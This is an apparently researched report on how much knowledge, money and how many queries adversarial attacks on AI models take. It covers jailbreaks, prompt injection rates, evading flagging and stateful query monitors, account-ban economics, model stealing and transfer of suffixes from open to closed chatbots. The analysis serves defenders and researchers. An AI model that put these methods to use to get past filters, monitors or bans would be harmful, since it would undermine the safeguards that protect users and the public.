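# How much attackers must know about an AI model, and what repeated attempts cost them

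## What an attacker needs to know and what each attempt costs

An attack on an AI system is an attempt to make a trained model do something its developer or user did not want. The attacker may change a photograph slightly so that an image classifier mislabels it. In a jailbreak, the attacker words a request so that a chatbot gives help its developer meant it to refuse. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. In data poisoning, the attacker plants material in a model's training data. Researchers have made all four attacks work in the laboratory.

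Such a demonstration proves that an attack exists, but not how likely anyone is to succeed against a target model, meaning one particular deployed model together with its filters and settings. That likelihood depends on what the attacker has to know about the target, how many attempts the attack takes, what each attempt costs, and whether the attacker has to start again with the next model.

Computer security had the same gap well before chatbots. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked why most internet users go unharmed each year, when harm should be everywhere if security is only as good as its weakest link. They argue that an attack on everyone at once has to be profitable on average, and a trick that works only occasionally is not. Knowing the name of someone's dog may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs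 far more than the information is worth. Herley (2013), in *When does Targeting make sense for an attacker?*, likewise suggested that the explanation may lie in economics rather than technology.

This argument applies to attackers who want money. Someone who wants to cause harm for its own sake has no break-even point, so for AI misuse, the money and time an attack takes matter mainly relative to the attacker's budget and patience.

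### Levels of access

At one extreme, the attacker has white-box access, which means they can read the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and compute with them. They can use the weights to calculate the gradient, which shows how each small change to an input would change the output. The attempts run on the attacker's own hardware, so they take only computing time and the developer sees none of them. Anyone has this access to an open-weight model, because its weights are free to download. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) treats white-box tests as the worst case, which gives an upper bound on the damage to expect.

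An attacker may also have only partial knowledge. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first decade, lists four things an attacker may or may not know: the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters. An attacker may also know the defence, but papers differ in what they call this. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reserves the term "transparent-box" for an attacker who knows the defence as well as the model, while *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes knowledge of the defence in white-box access. Two papers that report white-box results may therefore have tested attackers who knew different things.

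An attacker who can reach the target but doesn't have its weights has black-box access. They can send an input, or query, and see what comes back. Some services return scores, such as a probability for each possible label. The attacker can then compare the scores of slightly different inputs to learn which change helped. This in effect estimates the gradient, but it takes many queries. Other services return only the answer, so the attacker can't tell whether a small change helped until the answer flips, and the search usually takes longer.

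A safeguard classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones, may reveal even less, only whether it blocked the query. A systematic search can still make progress using these yes-or-no signals, including unreliable ones, if the attacker can collect enough of them.

Sometimes the attacker gets no feedback, either because they cannot query the target or because they never learn what happened, as when someone hides instructions on a web page and waits for an agent to read them. The attacker then has to develop the attack on a surrogate model, a stand-in they control, and hope the attack transfers, meaning that it works unchanged on the target. They cannot use the result of one attempt on the target to improve the next.

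### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent. All n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average, here 100. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, therefore means little unless we also know how many attempts the attacker gets.

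The formula applies to one target with a fixed p, not to an average over unequal targets. Suppose half the targets have p = 2% and the other half have p = 0. The average is still 1%, but 300 attempts on a randomly chosen target succeed only about half the time, because they almost always break a vulnerable target but can't succeed against the others. An attacker who picks a target at random and fails 100 times should conclude that there is about an 88% chance it is immune, and would do better to try another one.

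Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests against several leading models of the time. Success on each request followed the formula above, but the average over all requests rose far more slowly, roughly as a power law in the number of attempts, because a minority of requests had an extremely small p. Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, was the exception, with every request getting through within the attempts allowed. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, agrees that requests differ widely in how well the model resists them but disputes that the average follows an exact power law.

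Recent tests of planted instructions show how large the error can be. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Anthropic also published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives comparable figures for an older Claude model. The predictions in the table come from putting the single-attempt success rate into the formula.

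| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Prediction if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 per scenario | about 9 of 14 scenarios | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 per scenario | about 27 of 40 scenarios | 13 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed agent tasks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
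| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

In the computer-use test, the attacker succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times. All of these successes came in the same scenario, so the 0.54% is an average of a success rate of about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other thirteen.

Attempts can also be too similar to count separately. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison by the research organisation FAR.AI, discounts near-duplicates when estimating what a jailbreak costs to find. Ten working jailbreaks that are variants of one technique amount to little more than one weakness, and an attacker searching at random is less likely to find that weakness than any one of ten unrelated ones.

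All this makes the simple formula too pessimistic for the defender, but it can also be too optimistic, because p can change. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the method in response to the defence, and p may rise from one attempt to the next. After an AI assistant withstood 6,000 attempts, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, wrote that those failures don't guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would also fail. If the attempts had been independent and alike, they would put p below about 0.05% with 95% confidence, but only for those attackers using those methods.

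### The price of being caught

The only cost considered so far is what the service charges for each attempt. On a monitored service, the attacker can also lose the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argued in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that a flagged query, one that the defender's systems mark as suspicious, is worse for the attacker than an ordinary one because it can lead to throttling or suspension.

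Let an attempt cost c, and let it lead with probability b to the loss of an account worth a. Each attempt then costs c + ba on average, and the attacker needs 1/p of them, so the expected cost of one success is about

(c + ba) / p.

If each attempt costs $0.05 and has a 1% chance of success, and no accounts are banned, a success costs $5 on average. If each attempt also carries a 10% chance of losing a $20 account, the average rises to $205, because the attacker loses about ten accounts, worth $200, over the roughly 100 attempts needed. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) counts costs in much the same way for people who rig votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks AI models. It includes a one-off cost to prepare the attack, a cost for each account, and a cost for each action.

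The attacker's cost depends heavily on a, the price of an identity. *Identity Amortization* (2026) uses a price of about 15 cents for a phone-verified identity. At that price the same attacker, with the same 10% risk of a ban, pays $6.50 rather than $205, and the bans barely matter. The paper also shows a cheap way to raise the price. When a service allows many accounts per phone number, a bulk buyer can spread the cost of each SIM card over several of them. A limit of three accounts per number removes that saving, so sixty identities cost the full $8.74, while an honest user with one account pays nothing extra.

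An account with a paid AI service may well be harder to get than a phone number, since it can require a payment card or an identity document. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) concedes that an attacker could rotate across accounts to escape a defence that tracks each user, so it suggests stronger identity or payment checks.

The formula also holds only if the attacker can always get another account. Someone with only one usable identity has to succeed before being banned, and the chance of that is roughly p/(p + b). In the example, it is about 9%, however much money the person has.

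Published estimates of the cost of an attack often leave out bans. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of breaking leading models varies more than a hundredfold. They calculate this cost by multiplying the price of an attempt by the number of candidate jailbreaks and the number of attempts made with each. The calculation doesn't include the cost of lost accounts, so their figures fit an attacker who loses none.

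*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) measures an attacker's effort in time instead of money, then relates that time to the attacker's chance of success. It describes a hypothetical developer who hires a red team, people paid to evade the safeguards, and records how long they need to get a set of harmful requests answered. Instead of banning them, the developer tells them when a ban would have occurred and adds a time penalty, taken from a separate test of how hard it is to get around the identity checks. If evading the safeguards for r requests takes time E(r), a would-be attacker needs E(r) longer to reach the same chance of success as without the safeguards.

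The developer then compares the longer time with an estimate of how long such people persist. Suppose a project takes two months without safeguards, and half of those who start would keep going for two months but only one in ten would keep going for five. Safeguards that add three months would cut the number who finish by four-fifths, even though everyone who gave up could have succeeded by continuing. The authors call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and the persistence estimate is a judgement by experts. But anyone who wants to turn a delay into a probability of success needs some estimate of this kind.

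### More than one model

An attack also has a development cost, which the attacker pays before the first serious attempt. Call it F. Suppose there are M models, and that a share t of the other M − 1 fall to the finished attack unchanged. If the attacker has to start again for each of the rest, attacking all M costs about

F[1 + (1 − t)(M − 1)].

With F = $1,000 and M = 20, the total is $18,100 when t = 10% and $2,900 when t = 90%. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) also says that an attack that transfers spreads its cost over many deployments. M can also include successive versions of one model. If a developer updates a model every month and the old attack stops working, the attacker may have to pay again every month.

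The assumption that an attacker starts from nothing on each new model is probably too harsh. Timm and colleagues expected exact jailbreak texts from public sources to work less well, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they adapted the underlying mechanisms to new wording. An attacker who already knows a mechanism has a head start on the next model. If each fresh start cost a fifth of F, the total cost at t = 10% would fall from $18,100 to $4,420. A low transfer rate for finished attacks can therefore exaggerate how much protection models get from being different from one another.

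### Three kinds of attacker

Which of these costs matters depends on what the attacker is after.

Some attackers need to break one particular model. A thief who wants the files that a certain company's AI assistant can read gains nothing by breaking a different assistant. Only the resources needed to break that assistant matter to this attacker, and attacks that work on other models help only if they also work on this one. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018), which is about computer security generally, says that in such tailored attacks the attacker may have to modify an existing exploit to fit the target or engineer a new one. These attackers may also face a deadline, as when a spy has to get a secret before it loses its value.

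Other attackers need to reach many models, or many users of them. The formula with F and t applies to these attackers, as does a calculation of profit. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) defines the value of an attack as the profit per exploit times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit. A large upfront cost therefore leads attackers to prefer widely used software to programs with only a handful of users. According to *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling*, mass-produced attacks change with the whole population of possible targets, not with any single one. A defender who differs from most other targets may escape these attacks for a while without being especially secure.

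The last group will use whichever sufficiently capable model is cheapest to break. A person looking for help with a weapon does not care which company's model provides it and can "shop around", as Timm and colleagues put it. If nineteen models cost $100,000 each to break and an equally capable twentieth costs $100, this attacker pays $100, and doubling the cost of breaking the other nineteen would not change that. The average cost across the twenty models is about $95,000, which no attacker in this group would need to pay.

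The same company can face all three at once, and a safeguard that stops one may not affect another. Banning a would-be weapon-maker protects the company's own model, but it doesn't make the public safer if the person moves to a weaker competitor.

### Secrecy as a defence

Developers can also make attacks harder by not disclosing how their safeguards work. Security engineers distrust this approach because they hold that a defence should not depend on the secrecy of its design. This principle extends a rule from the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

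*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from a leading conference, all of which were claimed to hold against an attacker with white-box access. Seven of them relied on leaving the attacker without a usable gradient. These defences looked strong because standard attacks, which follow the gradient, failed against them. The three researchers approximated or recovered the missing information and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Although the designs were public, the defences had made the classifiers' mistakes harder to find without removing them, and keeping a design secret can do the same.

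*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* notes that even when a model's details are kept secret, an attacker can gain white-box knowledge from an insider or by reverse engineering the model before the main attack.

Anthropic calls its own tests deliberately permissive, because the attacker optimises directly against the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. It says real attackers usually have neither advantage, since they do not know the target deployment and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. The two obstacles compound, because an attacker who knows less needs more attempts. If not knowing the filters cuts the chance of success per attempt, p, from 1% to 0.1%, the expected cost in the earlier example rises from $205 to $2,050, and the attacker loses about 100 accounts instead of ten.

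This seems right, but the extra cost can disappear if someone publishes the hidden details, because p then returns to 1% for everybody. A ban, by contrast, still imposes a cost on each new attacker. A developer also cannot retrain a model as fast as a cryptographer can replace a stolen key, which takes moments. Clymer and colleagues accordingly give their red team information about the system and its safeguards. A developer who tests this way but still keeps the details private gets any protection that secrecy adds without relying on it.

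## Commercial prediction services: learning about a hidden model by querying it

A company that sells predictions usually keeps its model on its own servers, so an attacker who signs up as a customer has only black-box access. But every answer reveals some information about the model, and enough answers can make up for not having the weights. Researchers have studied how many answers that takes since at least 2005. Their counts for fooling a classifier on a single input range from a few hundred queries to several million, depending mostly on what the service returns and what kind of mistake the attacker needs.

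### The cheapest way past a filter

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, formalized the question, with spam filters as their main example. A spammer has an ideal message that sells best, and every change makes it sell a little worse. The spammer can send any message to the filter but sees only whether it gets through. The spammer wants to find the least damaging change that gets the message past the filter, and doesn't need to learn anything else about how the filter works.

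Let c(x) = 1 if the filter blocks message x and c(x) = 0 if it lets x through, and let a(x) be what the spammer loses by sending x instead of the ideal message. The spammer wants a message that achieves

min a(x) over all x with c(x) = 0,

and starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. In Lowd and Meek's definition, a type of filter is learnable if some algorithm always finds such a message with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features (the properties the filter looks at), the length of the filter's description and the length of the two starting messages. It is k-learnable if the algorithm always gets within a factor k of the minimum.

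The main results are about linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Many spam filters of the time worked this way. If the features are continuous and each change costs the spammer in proportion to its size, the spammer can get as close to the minimum cost as they like. The lowest-cost evasion is to change only the feature that lowers the total most per unit of cost, so the spammer only has to estimate the weights well enough to identify that feature. Each estimate is a search along a line. Every query halves the remaining range, so ten queries narrow it about a thousandfold.

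Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears, are harder for the attacker. Deciding whether a given word can change the verdict is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. If every word change counts equally, a spammer can still get a message through with at most twice the minimum number of changes, without working out the whole filter. Other types of classifier can be much harder to attack. If a filter lets through exactly two messages and the spammer knows only the one that requires more changes, they can find the other only by a lucky guess or an exhaustive search.

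A polynomial number of queries can still be large. Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and attacked each filter 1,000 times with each of three word lists. The median attack took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the list, and the longest took about 6.5 million. More than half of the disguised messages needed at most 17% more word changes than the optimum, and none needed more than 50% extra. These figures exclude the 16% of attacks on one filter and 28% on the other that never started because the spammer found no word that changed the verdict.

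The two researchers assumed that the spammer would send test messages to their own account and see which arrived, and nobody in the experiment tried to stop this. They also designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and expected that someone with knowledge of spam could use far fewer queries. They did not establish whether anything learned about a filter would still be useful after its owner retrained it.

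### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) queried the target model to label a set of images, trained a surrogate model on the labeled images, and attacked the surrogate.

The attacker starts with a small set of images of the kind the target classifies, asks the target to label them, and trains a surrogate model on those labels. This first surrogate is poor, but the attacker has its weights and can compute the directions in which its output changes fastest. The attacker shifts each image slightly in one of these directions, asks the target to label the new images, and trains the surrogate again on the larger set. After a few rounds, the surrogate's boundaries between classes are close enough to the target's to be useful for an attack. The attacker then uses the surrogate's gradient to alter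 as many images as they like and sends these to the target, hoping that images that fool the surrogate will also fool the target.

The first target was a classifier of handwritten digits hosted by MetaMind, which offered deep learning as an online service. Starting from 150 digits, the researchers trained a surrogate that read 81% of test digits correctly, compared with 95% for the target. The target still misread 84.24% of the images altered to fool the surrogate. The researchers then repeated the attack starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, doubling the labelled set in each of six rounds to reach 6,400. This surrogate was right only 67% of the time, but it was still good enough to produce altered images that fooled the target 78.72% of the time.

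Attacks on models hosted by Amazon and Google used 800 queries and reached success rates of 96.19% and 88.94%, respectively. The researchers measured these rates on 10,000 altered images, so the Amazon attack used one query for about every twelve successes. In the earlier cost formula, nearly all of the cost is development cost, F, and each further image adds almost nothing.

These attacks were carried out under easy conditions, though. The targets were models that the three companies' automated training services had built from images of digits the researchers uploaded. The researchers didn't know the models' weights or design, but they knew the task, and their surrogates for Amazon and Google started from images in the same public collection as the uploaded digits. The images were small and grey, with only ten classes, and the attack could change each pixel by up to 30% of the full brightness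 range. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) pointed out in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that nobody had yet shown this kind of surrogate training to work on complex photographs.

The result does count strongly against relying on hidden gradients for protection. Papernot and colleagues also tested defensive distillation, a defence that leaves the target with almost no usable gradient. A simple white-box attack on the defended model failed, but the same attack worked when computed on a surrogate, which had learned the target's boundaries without its defence. Training the target on altered images did help. With large alterations in training, only 1.31% of the surrogate's attacks of the same size succeeded, and 10.30% of somewhat larger ones.

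### Any wrong label, or a particular one

In all these success rates, any mistake by the model counts as a success. But an attacker may need a particular mistake, such as a face recognition system reporting one specific person.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured how much harder it is to make a second model give a chosen wrong label than just any wrong label. They took five public models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and altered 100 photographs to fool one model before trying them on the others. When any wrong label counted, between 61% and 95% of the images fooled the second model. When it had to give the label the attacker had chosen, between 0% and 4% succeeded, and stronger alterations didn't help.

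Their explanation comes from mapping which label each model gives as a photograph changes. Close to the original, the models mostly stop giving the correct label at the same points, but further out they give different wrong labels. An attack that makes one model mislabel an image will therefore often make another mislabel it too, but with a different wrong label.

Attacking several models at once works better. When Liu and colleagues altered images to fool four of the models together, the fifth gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of them. They then sent images to Clarifai, a company that sold image recognition, without knowing its model, training data or list of labels. Clarifai gave an irrelevant label to 57% of the images built on a single surrogate, and a label close to the attacker's choice to 2%. For images built on four surrogates together, the figures were 76% and 18%. These percentages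 are rough, because each is based on 100 images and on the researchers' own judgement of which labels were close.

The attack on Clarifai needed no queries for training, because the surrogate models were already public. At an 18% success rate, an attacker who can use any photograph would need five or six submissions on average to get roughly the chosen label once. But if the attacker must disguise one particular photograph, it may be among the 82% that fail, which leaves the attacker with nothing to improve on.

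For a filter that only accepts or blocks, the distinction disappears, because any mistake on a blocked input is the one the attacker wants. But the 76% figure does not apply to such filters. It comes from a model with 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds, where a small change to an image can produce a wrong label that is nearly right. A nudity filter has no such similar classes and is probably harder to fool.

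### Searching the target directly

An attacker can also skip the surrogate and search for the right alteration by querying the target directly. This takes many more queries per image, but it can succeed on nearly every image because the attack is fitted to the target.

If the service returns a score for every label, the attacker could measure how the score of the wanted label responds to each pixel separately. For a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, a single estimate of the gradient would then take 536,406 queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, instead changed all the pixels at once. They queried the image with faint random noise added and again with the same noise subtracted, compared the two scores, and averaged over 25 such pairs. The resulting estimate is crude, but it takes 50 queries and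 usually points in a useful direction.

They tested this on a public ImageNet model, using a randomly chosen wrong label as the attacker's target, and then gave the attacker less and less feedback. Clarifai's prices at the time give a sense of what the queries would have cost. The first 2,500 predictions were free, and after that it charged from $2.40 per thousand.

| What the service returns | Success rate | Median queries per image | Cost at Clarifai's price |
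|---|---|---|---|
| A score for every label | 99.2% | 11,550 | $22 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $113 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | about $6,500 |

Hiding the last score multiplies the number of queries the attack needs by more than fifty. Without a score, Ilyas and colleagues judged how secure a label was by adding noise to the image 50 times and counting how often the label survived, so replacing each score the service used to return takes 50 queries. A provider can therefore make this attack far more expensive by returning less, although honest customers lose the scores too.

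The same team also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that has several thousand labels, does not publish a list of them, and returns scores for only some of them on each image. They altered a photograph of skiers so that the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%, though a person would still see skiers. They had to allow alterations twice as large as in the laboratory tests. The paper gives only this one example, which shows that the attack was possible on a real service, but it does not report how many queries the attack took.

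Brendel and colleagues developed an attack that uses only the model's labels. It starts with an image that the target already gets wrong, however different it looks from the original, and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. On one ImageNet model, the attack took about 1.2 million queries on average before it stopped improving. DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations to find an alteration of similar size.

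Many of those queries went into making an already faint alteration fainter. In one of the team's examples, about 10,000 queries were enough to produce an image that any person would call a cat but the model classified as a dalmatian. Query counts from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on how small the researchers wanted the alteration to be. When the team tried two of Clarifai's models, for brands and for celebrities, most of the successful alterations had to be much larger than on the laboratory models, and some left visible noise.

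Later attacks need far fewer queries. In 2023, Debenedetti and colleagues ran several of these label-only attacks on an ImageNet model, and the most efficient, RayS, needed a median of 328 queries. The goal was easier, since any wrong label counted, but an older attack needed more than ten times as many for the same goal. Any estimate of how many queries an attack needs reflects the best method known when it was measured.

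### When the target flags queries

A service that recognises dog breeds has no reason to mind what its customers upload. A social media site that screens for nudity does, and there the attacker has to pay for each flagged query as well as each ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues write the total as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of one that the site flags. They found that at least half of the queries in every existing label-only attack they tested would have been flagged. For RayS it was 74%.

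The reason lies in a search that these attacks repeat many times. The attacker has to find where the verdict changes between an image that the filter accepts and the one it blocks. Suppose there are 1,000 possible positions. Halving the range each time takes about 10 queries, of which about 5 are flagged because they land on the blocked side. Moving up from the accepted side one position at a time takes up to 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. The researchers compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only a few eggs to break. A compromise is to take large steps first and then small ones, which requires at most about 63 queries and results in at most two flags.

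The cheapest search depends on how much a flag costs relative to an ordinary query. With these numbers, halving is cheapest when a flag costs less than about 18 ordinary queries. The compromise is cheapest between about 18 and 940, and moving up one position at a time is cheapest above that.

The ranking of whole attacks also changes. The next table shows what three attacks need to cause any error on an ImageNet model with alterations of the same size. The last two rows are calculated from the increases and reductions the paper reports.

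| Attack | Ordinary queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 799 | 953 |
| Boundary Attack (Brendel and colleagues) | 712 | 3,843 |
| OPT | 4,756 | 4,975 |
| OPT, one position at a time | about 1.7 million | 686 |
| HopSkipJump, adapted the same way | about 1.1 million | about 610 |

OPT needs the most queries of the three, but with the careful search it sets off fewer flags than the original HopSkipJump. That reduction is probably not worth more than a million extra uploads. For HopSkipJump, the careful version is worthwhile only if a flag is over 3,000 times as bad for the attacker as an ordinary query. Debenedetti and colleagues guess from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so the careful version may or may not be worthwhile. They conclude that attacks of this kind may not be worth mounting against a real site.

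RayS, which measures the size of an alteration differently, gave the attacker a much better trade-off between extra queries and fewer flags. The team tested it on a commercial nudity detector with 200 images. The original version needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, and the careful version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. The careful version is therefore better for the attacker if avoiding a flag is worth making about one extra query. Both versions left noticeable noise in the images, but the content was still recognizable.

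Every query to the detector cost the same and none led to a penalty, so the cost of being flagged is a projection. Under a policy like Meta's, which restricts an account for a day after seven violations, the researchers estimated that the careful attacker would need about 12 accounts and the other attacker about 25. At $20 an account, one image would cost the careful attacker $240 and the other $500. A phone-verified identity can cost 15 cents, which would bring the totals down to $1.80 and $3.75, too little to deter anyone. A patient attacker could also wait out the restrictions and use fewer accounts.

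Surrogates look more attractive when attacks are compared by the number of flags they raise, because work on a surrogate raises none. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore call transfer attacks perfectly stealthy, though a finished image that fails to transfer will presumably raise a flag. If each image gets through with probability p, independently of the others, the attacker raises 1/p − 1 flags on average before the first success. That is fewer than 79 whenever p is above 1.25%, so a spammer with many pictures may do better with an unreliable transfer attack than with the best search on the target. Someone who has to post one particular picture can't count on this, because variants of it will tend to fail together. The advantage also doesn't hold if the attacker first has to train the surrogate on the site's own decisions, since the training images must include some that the site blocks.

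### Linking one query to another

Every direct search sends long series of nearly identical images, which honest customers seldom do. Even without flags, a provider can exploit this weakness by storing recent queries and acting when a new one is too similar to an old one.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) examined four defences that work this way. The earliest compares each query with others from the same account and bans the account when it finds a match. An attacker can get around it by spreading queries over many cheap accounts. Blacklight, a later design, compares each query with those of all customers, so extra accounts don't help, and it refuses the matching query instead of banning anyone. Its designers reported that no existing attack succeeded against it. Blacklight has to clear its stored queries about once a day,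 but they calculated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years.

Apart from some simple disguises, the attacks in those tests weren't designed to get around the defence. Feng and colleagues built adaptive attacks, and the best of them raised the success rate from near zero to almost 100% against all four defences, one of which protects a malware detector rather than an image classifier. The attackers didn't know which defence was running, or whether there was one, and the defences stayed on throughout. Broadly, the attack works because the attacker learns something from each refusal about which queries the defence treats as similar. When the researchers changed the defences in response, the attacks still had a high success rate.

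This result is serious for any provider that relies on such a defence alone, but it applies less to one that also bans accounts. An attacker whose query is refused loses only the price of that query, and so has little reason not to probe. A ban reveals the same information, but the attacker also loses the account, so the cost of the attack again depends on the price of an identity. Bans are also hard to combine with detection across accounts, because two strangers may innocently upload the same popular picture.

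The two kinds of monitoring probably work better together than alone. An attacker who wants to avoid flags moves towards the boundary in tiny steps, which produces the series of near-duplicates that a similarity check is designed to detect. Debenedetti and colleagues left such checks out when they calculated the effort an attack takes, so their careful attacks may take more effort than they calculated against a site that uses both.

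### Copying the model itself

An attacker may also query a model to get a copy of it, either to avoid paying for the original or to study it in private. Researchers call this model stealing or model extraction. The attacker trains a surrogate as before, but a copy that is good enough for finding the target's mistakes may be a poor replacement for it. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, distinguish three measures of success and complain that many papers report too few of them. Accuracy is how often the copy gives the right answer. Fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the target, including when the target is wrong. Transferability is how often an attack that fools the copy also fools the target. The MetaMind surrogate built from trackpad drawings had 67% accuracy and 78.72% transferability, so it was useful for attacking the target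 but would have been a poor replacement for it.

Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour, of which 47 were about image classifiers. Only a small fraction of these 47 can be compared, because their assumptions about what the attacker knows differ so much. In some, the attacker has images from the same source as the target's training data, while in others the attacker has no real images. Some also assume that the attacker knows the target's design. The number of queries ranges from under 10,000 to over a million. Few of the papers state their assumptions explicitly, and some state one set but test another, so Oliynyk and colleagues had to infer most of the assumptions from the experiments. Work on other kinds of model, including language models, was still too scattered for general conclusions.

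The survey also sorts targets by what they return. Besides returning labels and scores, some services explain their predictions with a map of the parts of an image that mattered most. Services compute these maps from the model's gradients, which black-box access is supposed to hide.

Language models return more than a label, and one experiment showed that this can expose some of their actual weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, attacked the last step of the computation. At that point the model has condensed the text so far into a list of d numbers, h, and multiplies it by a large matrix W to get a score for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary:

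z = Wh.

The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and d is much smaller, so the score lists z can differ in only d independent ways, whatever the inputs. An attacker who reconstructs enough of these lists can count the independent ways to find d, and can then work out W up to an unknown change of coordinates. More queries can't remove this ambiguity, because for any invertible matrix G, WG⁻¹ and Gh produce exactly the same scores as W and h.

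For less than $20, the team recovered this matrix for two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found that d was 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. They also found d for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much more widely used model, and estimated that recovering its full matrix would cost less than $2,000. The attack depended on details of the interface, particularly the options to raise the scores of chosen tokens and read the resulting probabilities. After the researchers told OpenAI and Google about the attack, both companies changed their interfaces to make it harder, and OpenAI restricted the use of those two options together.

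The matrix W is a small part of a large model. If a model had a trillion weights, a vocabulary of 100,000 and d = 10,000, W would hold a billion numbers, or 0.1% of the total. Most of the computation happens in the layers before it, and an attacker also needs those layers to compute how a change to the input affects the output. Spending $2,000 to recover W would therefore not have given an attacker white-box access to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attacker would still have had to estimate the gradient with queries or use one from a surrogate model.

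## Attacks found on open models and tried on closed ones

An attacker who cannot read a closed model's weights can develop attacks on an open-weight model as a surrogate. With image classifiers, this often worked when the attacker would accept any wrong label, but rarely when they needed a particular one. The approach is more appealing with language models because many open-weight chatbots resemble closed ones. If attacks transferred reliably from open chatbots to closed ones, the attacker would need to know almost nothing about the target.

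Transfer rates measured since 2023 range from zero to 100%. The high rates come mostly from closely related models or from targets with weak safety training. Most of the later tests did not involve a closed target.

### Suffixes developed on Vicuna

Zou, Wang and colleagues automated the search for jailbreaks in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Their program used the gradients of open-weight models to find suffixes, strings of mostly meaningless text that make a model more likely to comply when added to the end of a harmful request. They developed three suffixes on 25 requests, using two sizes of the chatbot Vicuna and, for one suffix, also two sizes of Guanaco. They joined these three to make a fourth. They then sent 388 new requests to five closed models.

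| Closed model | Request alone | Best single suffix | Any of the four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column, the basis for the paper's headline claims, allows the attacker up to four attempts at each request. (Elsewhere the paper gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.) PaLM 2's 66% is not comparable with the other figures because the model also had eight chances to answer each attempt, or up to 32 answers per request. The attempts were far from independent. If they had been independent, the success rates of the separate suffixes on GPT-4 would predict a combined rate of at least 65%, so the suffixes must often have failed on the same requests.

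Even so, nobody had shown automatically generated jailbreaks transferring to commercial chatbots at such rates before. The attacker needed no knowledge of the closed models and only a few queries per request. One of the researchers also took the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spent at most 30 seconds rewording each, and got nearly all of them answered.

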